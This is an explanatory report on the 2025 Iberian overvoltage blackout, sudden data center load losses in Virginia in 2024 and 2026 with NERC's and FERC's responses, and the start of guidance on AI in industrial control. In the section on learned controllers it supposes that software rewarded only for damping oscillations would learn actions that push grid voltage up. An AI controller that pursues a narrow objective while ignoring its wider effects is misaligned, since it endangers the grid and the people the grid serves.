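In Europe's alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 times a second. Motors, lamps and heaters use most of the energy. The power that does this useful work is called active power and is measured in megawatts (MW). The rest of the energy flows into the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment and back out in every cycle. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. The voltage rises where production exceeds absorption.

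In *Iberian blackout*, the power engineer Janusz Bialek explains that a transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is roughly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. For example, a line that produces 100 MVAr and absorbs 120 at full current absorbs 20 overall, which lowers the voltage. At half the current, it absorbs only a quarter as much, 30 MVAr, so it produces 70 overall, which raises the voltage. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends toward high voltage.

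Large conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously to hold the voltage near a target. Grid operators also use shunt reactors, which are big coils that absorb reactive power while switched on. In Spain, staff switch them by hand. Voltage has to be controlled locally, so a power station in the north can do little about high voltage in the south.

A grid can also oscillate. Its spinning generators turn in step, as if springs joined them. After a disturbance, generators in one region can swing against those in another, and power surges back and forth between them until the swings die away. Operators can damp the swings by raising the voltage, connecting more lines or sending less power between regions. Connecting more lines and sending less power also tend to raise the voltage, because they reduce the current in each line.

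### The oscillations before the collapse

The day was clear and steady, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. At 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began to oscillate at 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The oscillation lasted about five minutes. At 12:19 a slower one began, with Iberia swinging against eastern Europe about once every five seconds for three minutes.

Investigators traced the first oscillation to power converters in southern Spain, but experts differ on what went wrong. Bialek blames malfunctioning controls at one solar plant. *Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) describes a feedback loop among several electronic devices, none of which has to malfunction. Repairing one plant would remove the cause if Bialek is right, but on Kritzinger's account the oscillation could return even if every device passed inspection.

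The operators followed a protocol that Spain and France had agreed on. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) recounts that they cut exports to France, set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power, and switched 11 transmission lines back into service. They had also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. By 12:32 it had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV) on the 400 kV grid, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the operators' measures had left less room for a further rise.

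### Ninety seconds

The fullest public account of the final report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the Panel's summary give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants begin to cut their output, by about 500 MW in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, taking 727 MW |
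| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, taking 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect; the link to Morocco has already gone |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops |

The blackout cut off all load on both mainland grids, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 am the next day, after about 12 hours, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 am, after nearly 16 hours.

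The first step shows how an ordinary change in output could raise the voltage. Spanish rules had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a constant proportion to their active power. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing $P$ megawatts absorbs

$$Q = P\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.2\,P.$$

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses this to estimate that the 500 MW drop removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada transformer's disconnection removed another 165 MVAr, more than the earlier drop had. Smaller wind and solar units also reduced their output or disconnected. Some rooftop panels shut off because of the high voltage, so the homes they supplied began to draw power from the grid.

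Whether one plant's disconnection spreads to others depends on how much it raises the voltage. Suppose ten plants have fixed protection settings that disconnect them at voltages 1 kV apart, from 431 to 440 kV. When the voltage reaches 431 kV, the first plant disconnects. If this raises the voltage by 0.8 kV, it stops at 431.8 kV and the other nine plants stay on. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.2 kV, the first takes it to 432.2 kV, which disconnects the second plant. That raises it to 433.4 kV, which disconnects the third, and so on through all ten. The grid loses one plant or ten depending on a difference of 0.4 kV per disconnection, and testing a single plant would not show which will happen.

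Now suppose that other plants cancel half of each rise. The 1.2 kV rise becomes 0.6 kV, and the cascade stops at the first plant. Albustami and Taha describe the blackout as a contest between these two loops, with voltage control pushing the voltage down and disconnections pushing it up. The final report found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still switched off at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect it.

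Automatic load shedding then cut off customers, as it does when the frequency falls, to match demand to the remaining supply. But customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, and cutting it off also reduces the current in the lines. Bialek explains that the voltage therefore rose further and more plants disconnected. The Panel found that the scheme worked as designed. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of power, not for too much voltage, though the collapse was probably unavoidable by then.

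### Settings that suited one plant

A fixed power factor is easy to specify and check, and it caused little trouble when renewable plants were few. But it makes a plant adjust its reactive power to its own output, not to the voltage. If output falls while the voltage is rising, the plant absorbs less reactive power just when the grid needs it to absorb more. Portugal requires its renewable plants to help control the voltage automatically. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and lost power because Spain did. The comparison suggests that the fixed power factor rule mattered more than the solar panels, though the two grids differ in other ways.

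Protection settings were a separate weakness. Some plants disconnected below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

The control room could not reliably tell from its own voltage readings how close a plant was to disconnecting, because many protection devices measure the voltage inside the plant or on the other side of a transformer, where it can be proportionally higher. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives 417.9 kV on the grid side of the Granada transformer when its overvoltage protection acted. The last readings near Badajoz were 434.0 kV where the plants connected and about 430 kV at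 the substation. All three voltages were within Spain's limit.

The official scale for rating incidents did not count the overvoltage as a violation. According to gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reprints part of the final report, the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. That threshold may suit equipment that overheats slowly, but the grid collapsed before 30 seconds had passed.

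Conventional power stations were supposed to control the voltage, and several large ones did so poorly. Spanish rules required each plant to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and the Panel found that some missed this target. The rules set no standard for how quickly a plant had to respond and no financial penalty for missing the target. Even a plant that met the target could miss the reference level for 15 minutes in every hour, ten times as long as the collapse took.

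The layer view explains some of these failures well. A plant that disconnects below the required voltage is a faulty part, and an inspector can find and fix it without studying the rest of the grid. But a renewable plant at a fixed power factor was following the rules. Its effect depended on how many other plants did the same and on what else nearby could absorb reactive power, much as with the two controllers that each passed their test. Better rules for individual plants can prevent much of the problem, but working out those rules requires studying the whole grid.

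### Why more inertia would not have saved the grid

Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. The heavy spinning machines in conventional power stations resist changes in speed, which slows a fall in frequency after a plant fails. In these commentators' view, Spain had replaced too many of those machines with solar panels, which have no spinning mass.

The Panel simulated the grid with much higher inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The disconnections weakened the forces that hold generators in step, and did so too quickly for extra spinning mass to help. The German think tank Agora Energiewende adds that about 30% of Spain's generation was providing inertia just before the blackout, and that the grid had previously run stably at that level.

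Conventional power stations can also control voltage, and the Panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More of these stations might therefore have helped, but because of their voltage control, not the weight of their machines. Renewable plants with suitable settings could have provided that control too.

### The dispute over responsibility

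The Panel did not assign liability, and the main parties have blamed one another. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, blames the conventional plants it had engaged to control the voltage, which fell short. It also had reason to fault the rules because, according to UKERC, it had noticed that renewable plants weren't providing voltage control and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

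The generating companies answer that Red Eléctrica planned the day badly. Marina Serrano, head of their association, Aelec, said Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous (spinning) generation and failed to act on repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). One piece of evidence is that when a power station in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

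*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, supports parts of the generators' case. EPRI found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, that overvoltage had disconnected plants and customers before, and that the operators' actions against the oscillations had treated symptoms without resolving the cause. EPRI also asked why the operators hadn't started hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use for damping. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the companies in the dispute, paid for the review, and EPRI says it does not assign blame.

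The government's own investigation, in June 2025, found errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, according to Carbon Brief. The government has rejected the claim that its support for renewables exposed the country to a blackout, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The Panel's findings support the government on the technology but less so on the rules, since public authorities had kept the fixed power factor and set no penalty for poor voltage control.

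These accounts are mostly compatible. If a collapse needs several conditions, each party can truthfully say that it would not have happened had another party acted differently. Too few plants were controlling the voltage, and some of the running plants controlled it badly. It is more useful to ask, as Leveson would, who had a duty to keep enough fast voltage control available and to check that it worked. Red Eléctrica had the broadest duty and the best view, but it couldn't see every plant's internal voltage or write its own rules.

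Missing evidence also keeps the dispute open. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the Panel as saying it could not explain some early disconnections because the plants' owners said they had no fault records. Many clocks were too poorly synchronized to establish the exact order of events. The Panel also had connections to the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows that experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led it, but its members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC.

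The CNMC is now deciding on penalties. It considers Red Eléctrica responsible but has also opened cases against Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) reported that possible fines of 558 million euros were pending in June 2026. The first penalties the CNMC has proposed are for minor breaches and are capped at 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

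### Recommendations and changes by late 2026

The Panel's recommendations are voluntary. On voltage, it mainly recommends that generators respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as most of Europe does. It also recommends that grid operators check protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before they combine to cause a blackout. It wants small solar installations to be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. It also calls for better monitoring of oscillations and for emergency plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency.

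Spain has made the most visible progress on the first of these. At the end of October, Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that renewable plants with a combined capacity of 15,000 MW could provide voltage control, 46% of the eligible capacity and 5,000 MW more than three months earlier. The government has also approved a decree updating the technical requirements for connecting to the grid, according to *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión* (Ingenieros.es).

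In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas plants running to stabilize the grid. Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026) puts the cost to renewable producers at 120 million euros. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of the extra gas. Acosta reports that the use of gas plants to relieve constraints on the grid has begun to fall as more renewable plants start controlling voltage.

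To restart the grid, operators have to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect other plants and customers step by step. On the day of the blackout, this failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbors. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reported that the CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever comprehensively tested the process. Some of the stations in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The Panel wants realistic restart tests every three years.

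The European Commission opened a case against Spain in October 2026 because the government still hadn't submitted a plan for electricity emergencies that was due in January, El Español reported in *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026).

### What a learned controller might change

The Panel's findings don't concern learned controllers, so what follows is inference. The most obvious problem on 28 April was that the response to rising voltage was too slow, and a faster response doesn't require AI. A fixed rule that connects a shunt reactor when the voltage passes a threshold would act in time, provided engineers coordinate it with the other controls.

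Machine learning might help more with choosing among actions that have conflicting effects. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning, and warned that operators can switch equipment faster than their software can check the consequences. Albustami and Taha built a method that screens such actions using the grid's equations, without machine learning. In simulations that included a 2,000-node model, it flagged every event that quickly led to further disconnections. The method requires the protection settings at each plant, or at least a range for them, and a learned system would too. If its only input were the grid's voltages, it would have received a reading of 417.9 kV at Granada, which gave little indication of danger.

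Software could also repeat the operators' problem if its objective were too narrow. If it were rewarded only for damping oscillations, it would probably learn to connect lines and cut exports, which would raise the voltage just as the operators' actions did. The Nashville researchers had a similar problem when they rewarded a car for saving its own fuel and the traffic behind it did not benefit. Designers could add voltage to the objective, but they would first have to recognize that damping oscillations in this way affects it. Past data would not help much because Europe had never had an overvoltage blackout, and the software would learn the wrong behavior from a simulator that modeled every plant's protection settings as correct.

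Learned controllers at the plants could respond to voltage better than a fixed power factor does, but so could the ordinary voltage regulators that engineers already know how to build. Bialek worries that grids are replacing physics, which never fails, with software, which can. He overstates the reliability of conventional generators, several of which controlled voltage poorly on the day, but his concern applies more strongly to software that learns. An investigator can calculate a plant's contribution to the voltage rise with one multiplication if its power factor is fixed. To do the same for a learned controller, the investigator would need the exact version of the software and the readings it received, from companies that in 2025 often couldn't supply even a fault record.

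If many plants used one supplier's model, the same error could also make hundreds of them respond wrongly at once. On 28 April, the three main groups of disconnections took about 20 seconds, which was too short for control-room operators to respond but long enough for fast automatic voltage control, if Spain had had enough of it. If identical controllers all made the same mistake, there might be even less time to respond.

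## AI data centers and the stability of the North American grid

In Spain, power plants that disconnected to protect their own equipment helped bring down the grid. Large customers can disconnect too. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia stopped taking about 1,500 MW from the grid within a minute and a half and switched to backup power. The grid's operators hadn't expected this drop in demand, but it didn't cause a blackout.

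AI affects this grid as a customer, through how much power its computers use and how quickly that can change. Nobody had given it any control over the grid. The Virginia event is also only partly about AI. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, attributes the whole loss to data centers but doesn't separate AI from web hosting, storage and other computing.

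### Frequency and ride-through

The speed of a grid's generators sets its frequency, which in North America is 60 hertz. A grid has little storage, so generation has to match demand from second to second. If demand drops suddenly, the generators still receive as much steam, gas or water as before, and the surplus speeds them up. The frequency then rises at an initial rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

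where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the surplus power and $E$ is the energy of motion stored in the spinning machines. Suppose $E$ is 1,000,000 megawatt-seconds, a plausible figure for a very large grid. A surplus of 1,500 MW then raises the frequency by 0.045 Hz in the first second. On a grid with a tenth of the spinning mass, the rise would be ten times as fast. Governors, the modern relatives of the spinning balls on early steam engines, then reduce the generators' output until supply matches demand again. Losing so much load also raises the voltage, as it did in Spain.

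Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance. When a line has a short circuit, the voltage nearby drops until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. If power plants shut down at every dip, a small fault could cause a much larger failure, so grid operators require plants to ride through it. NERC has no ride-through standard for data centers.

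Uninterruptible power supplies protect data centers by taking over as soon as the voltage drops. Most use batteries and normally return the computers to grid power once the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these systems back to grid power by hand, so the data center stays off the grid much longer.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

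The Virginia event began when a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. Breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so utilities program breakers to reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared. These breakers tried three times at each end. Because the fault remained, each attempt caused another voltage dip, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

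| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A makes its last try |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B makes its last try |

Many of the data centers had a control that counted dips. It typically allowed two in a minute. On the third, the site switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. In a NERC presentation, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule makes sense for a single building, because the batteries can't last long and several dips in quick succession may mean the supply is about to fail.

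About 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. Up to then, the voltage had been low for a total of 166 milliseconds.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the breakers' reconnection attempts and the counters. If the utility had delayed every attempt after the second dip by 45 seconds, the six dips in the table would have come at 0, 0.5, 60.9, 66.3, 121.2 and 126.7 seconds. No 60-second period would have contained three dips, so a counter with the typical setting would not have triggered. If the data centers had instead raised the counter's limit from three dips to four, the loss would have come only about five seconds later. A limit of five would have prevented it.

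The grid coped easily this time. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors.

### Why planning studies missed it

Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that NERC compared such an event to a large nuclear plant starting up instantly and without warning.

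Since 2022, NERC has analyzed numerous unexpected disconnections by data centers and similar customers. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), planning studies predicted none of them. MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* (2026) partly attributes this to assumptions based on traditional industrial customers. A factory's response to a voltage dip depends mostly on the physics of its motors, which planners know well, while a data center's response depends on settings that its owner or an equipment supplier chose. Utilities often didn't have those settings.

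Even a planner with a good model of the batteries could have missed the problem by simulating one fault at a time, because a counter set to three has no effect on the first dip. To catch it, the study would have had to include the settings at both ends of the line, the repeated reconnection attempts and the counter.

### A larger repeat in July 2026

The same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, data centers drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power. This was the largest such transfer experienced by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility.

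A conductor had pulled free from its fitting on a 230 kV line in Virginia, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. The breakers again cleared every fault correctly. In about a minute, demand in Dominion's area fell 22%, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, about twice the 2024 increase, after the loss of two and a half times as much load.

Dominion recorded the loss in two parts, 2,970 MW at 7:56:33 and another 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM says the first loss raised the voltage, which made more data centers disconnect. The same loop brought down the Iberian grid, except that power plants were disconnecting there instead of customers. In Virginia, automatic equipment and operators stopped the loop by bringing the voltage down. The second loss may have had another cause, though, because the breakers had made two more attempts to reconnect the line 10 to 15 seconds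 earlier.

Counters may have played a part again. By Dominion's timeline, the line had faulted four times in 21 seconds just before the first loss, enough to trigger a counter with a limit of three faults in a minute. But neither PJM nor Dominion had named the counters as the cause, and PJM referred more generally to poor ride-through. PJM quoted Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying, "These data centers are too sensitive."

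### How AI training makes demand swing

Data centers have disconnected from the grid regardless of what their computers were doing, but training a large AI model causes a separate problem. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results and wait for one another before starting the next step. They use much more power while computing than while communicating. Because they all switch at the same time, the whole building's demand rises and falls with them.

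An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose 50,000 chips each draw 1,000 watts while computing and 400 watts while waiting, and spend 80% of the time computing. In step, they make demand swing by

$$50{,}000 \times 600\ \text{W} = 30\ \text{MW}.$$

If each chip switched at random moments instead, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical fluctuation in total demand would be only

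$$600\ \text{W} \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} \times \sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 54\ \text{kW}.$$

Ordinary web traffic is closer to the second case, because millions of users don't click in step.

"Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters" (2025), by Esha Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements from production training jobs that show these large swings in every step. The swings grow as training jobs get bigger, but Choukse and colleagues worry even more about their frequency. If the swings match a natural frequency of the grid or its generators, the resulting oscillations can build up and damage equipment. A training job with a five-second step, for example, would produce swings at about the same frequency as the slower oscillation on the Iberian grid in April 2025.

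Choukse and colleagues examine remedies at three levels, using real hardware and Microsoft's power simulator. Software can give the chips filler work while they wait. The chips can enforce a minimum power draw and limit how quickly their demand rises or falls. Batteries in the data center can charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. They recommend combining these remedies because each has drawbacks.

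In the invented example, the chips draw 44 MW on average without smoothing. Filler work that kept them at a constant 50 MW would use about 14% more electricity and produce nothing. A battery would waste far less. With a five-second step, it would have to store only about 7 kilowatt-hours, perhaps a tenth of the capacity of an electric car's battery, but it would have to absorb that energy in one second, at 24 MW, more than 17,000 times a day. *EasyRider* (2026), a later study of how to smooth the power swings from training, cites research on how lithium cells age under many small charging cycles.

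These remedies mostly fit the view of AI as a control layer, since one company usually controls the training software and can test the result at its own meter. But whether power swings at a given frequency are dangerous depends on the grid outside, so the company needs the utility to tell it which frequencies to avoid.

### NERC's seven actions

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, for only the third time. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for companies that plan, own or operate the grid. The alert did not go to data center owners, who were not registered with NERC.

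| Action | What NERC wants grid companies to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Models | Collect each site's settings and simulate how it responds to disturbances |
| 2. Studies | Work out how much load an area can take and which faults could make a lot of it disappear |
| 3. Changes | Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or turns to a new use such as AI training |
| 4. Commissioning | Test the finished site and compare it with its model |
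| 5. Faults | Fix weaknesses on the grid's side and work with owners on ride-through |
| 6. Recorders | Record what each site does during a disturbance |
| 7. Communication | Set up ways to give data centers operating instructions |

The first action calls for dynamic models, which show how a site's demand changes in the moments after a fault. A simpler model that treats the site as a fixed number of megawatts could not have predicted the 2024 event. NERC wants planners to collect the settings of backup supplies and protective devices, how quickly demand can rise and fall, and the voltage and delay at which a site reconnects. It also wants them to model the computers separately from the cooling equipment and find out what the site is used for, including whether it trains AI.

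A model's accuracy depends on its data, which commissioning tests are meant to check. NERC wants tests at full load and no load and, if possible, with the voltage 10% above and below normal while the computers are running. These tests are worthwhile but much gentler than a real fault. In Virginia in 2024, the voltage dropped six times, by 60 to 75%. A site could pass the commissioning tests and still disconnect at the third such dip.

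Fault recorders can fill some of that gap, because their data lets engineers test the model against every real fault. NERC wants them to record continuously at low resolution and to switch to high resolution when a disturbance occurs. Investigators in Spain lacked such records for some of the early disconnections.

The fifth action calls for measures to ensure that ordinary faults don't cut off data centers, but it excludes reductions that customers start themselves, which made up all of the 2024 loss. For those reductions, NERC only wants utilities to work with customers, where possible, on riding through as much as their equipment can stand.

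### What the alert required

NERC's Level 3 alert states that companies are not obliged to take the actions and face no penalty for leaving them out. Several press reports wrongly described the actions as compulsory. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* carries the headline "NERC issues Level 3 alert, mandates action", and Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* has a heading about "Mandatory Actions".

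They did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. They had 33 questions to answer, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The reporters' mistake is understandable, since NERC itself had announced actions that companies "must implement".

NERC was due to send the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves its standards, a summary of the August answers within 30 days. No public version appears to have been released by early December 2026, so it is unclear how many companies have taken the actions. According to ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), the answers to an earlier, less serious alert in September 2025 showed that many companies had no process for coordinating protection settings with large customers, and many were waiting for another organization, usually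 the regional grid operator.

### Binding rules

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC gave NERC until the end of the year to file binding standards because it wanted more certainty than voluntary deadlines could give (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, expects a decision in early 2027.

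The new rules would let NERC register data center owners and operators directly. As proposed, they apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. NERC's earlier draft started at 20 MW and 60 kV. A threshold for individual sites can miss the combined risk from many smaller sites. Thirty sites of 49 MW each could remove 1,470 MW at once, almost as much as Virginia lost in 2024, and none would have to register.

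This first set of standards covers connection requirements and modeling data. It doesn't set a minimum for ride-through. Wharton expects a further standard to do that in 2027. If FERC approves the first set, planners may soon be able to predict the next big loss before any NERC standard requires data centers to prevent it.

Regional rules are moving faster. On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for new and existing data centers of 50 MW or more. The requirements would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. It already serves about 10,000 MW of such customers and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

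Ride-through requirements have been in force in Texas since 1 August 2026. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, reports that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, and takes this as proof that firm rules needn't slow construction. Cooper runs a company that sells power equipment to data centers. Because the sites haven't opened, they can't show how well the standard works in a real fault.

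### The industry's reply

Some industry engineers accept most of the criticism but think better settings and equipment can solve the problem. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity, calls a data center "a protection system that happens to compute". Savalia argues that each device did its job and no individual setting was wrong. Switching to a battery costs the owner almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive, so designers made the devices quick to switch. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site, and thousands of devices ended up reacting the same way.

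Savalia wants data centers to coordinate their settings with the way utilities reconnect lines, and to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. Utilities would have to publish the timing of their breakers so that data centers could coordinate with it. Owners also have a reason to share their settings. Texas planners assume that a data center with unknown settings will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and won't reconnect during the simulation, but they model a site more favorably if it can document better performance.

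This is a good solution to the problem of the counters. In the 2024 timings, a 45-second delay on one side or a limit of five dips on the other would have been enough. But Savalia concedes that some installed equipment can't do what ride-through requires, and that some changes would take years. Riding through also exposes the computers to more of each disturbance, and the owner bears that risk while everyone on the grid benefits.

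The reply supports the layer view of the remedy, since engineers can change settings without understanding anything about AI. But it supports the environment view of the diagnosis, because someone had to look at the breakers and the data centers together to discover that the settings conflicted. A new utility timer or cluster of data centers could also create the conflict again.

### The four questions for a customer

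Suddenly switching off AI data centers is itself a problem for the grid, so the option to remove AI when it causes trouble is less reassuring here than it normally is in the layer view. In 2024 and 2026, data centers disconnected themselves from the grid, and their own fallback worked perfectly for them. Disconnecting them safely requires a gradual reduction that generators can follow. Reconnection must also be gradual. NERC warned after the 2024 event that large customers reconnecting all at once could cause a second disturbance.

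To predict how the grid will respond to a fault, planners need to model the data centers but not the AI models running inside them. They need each site's protection settings, reconnection delays and rates of change in power demand. For a site that trains AI, they also need the size and frequency of its swings in demand. A new training job can change both without any change to the electrical equipment, so NERC has good reason to want a new review when a site's use changes.

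When the voltage dips, a data center's batteries take over within milliseconds. This protects the servers, but the grid suddenly loses the building's demand, which affects every generator on the network. The grid has so far handled losses of up to 3,800 MW. In July 2026, PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, when its rules allow 30. But larger losses may be possible. Dominion puts the combined maximum load of its two main data center clusters in northern Virginia at more than 6,400 MW, though the two don't necessarily peak at the same time.

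Data center designers copied settings that suited one building, and utilities kept breaker sequences that suited lines with ordinary customers. Both sides have started to adapt, mostly separately. Chip makers now build in power smoothing, while grid operators write ride-through rules. If each side retunes its equipment without telling the other, their improvements may create a new conflict.

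## Government guidance on AI in industrial control systems

NERC's alert concerned AI data centers as customers of the grid. Five months earlier, on 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice about AI inside the control systems of power stations, waterworks and similar sites. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, joined by agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment.

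The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, though the agencies say owners can also apply it to older kinds of automation.

### The Purdue model

Engineers often draw an industrial site as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the offices at the top. In a waterworks, the sensor in a tank is at Level 0, and the small computer that starts a pump when the tank runs low is at Level 1. Operators watch the pump from Level 2, and the records for the whole site are at Level 3. Billing and planning happen at Levels 4 and 5.

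| Level | What is there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small, ready-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions |
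| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models, which estimate a number or a category from past data, are mostly used at Levels 0 to 3. Language models are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied out of the plant. The agencies present this division as typical practice, but they also give a safety reason for keeping language models away from the machinery. These models can invent plausible answers, so they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

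In the table, AI acts on physical equipment only at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3 it alerts people or recommends something. The table therefore leaves out some of the most important installations in use. The software at Hwaseong and in Google's cooling plants supervises a whole process and changes its settings, so an owner who wants to copy either won't find a matching example.

The Purdue model also describes devices and networks, not the water. It is useful for deciding which computers may exchange data, but it would not have revealed the problem with the two overcorrecting controllers.

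### The four principles

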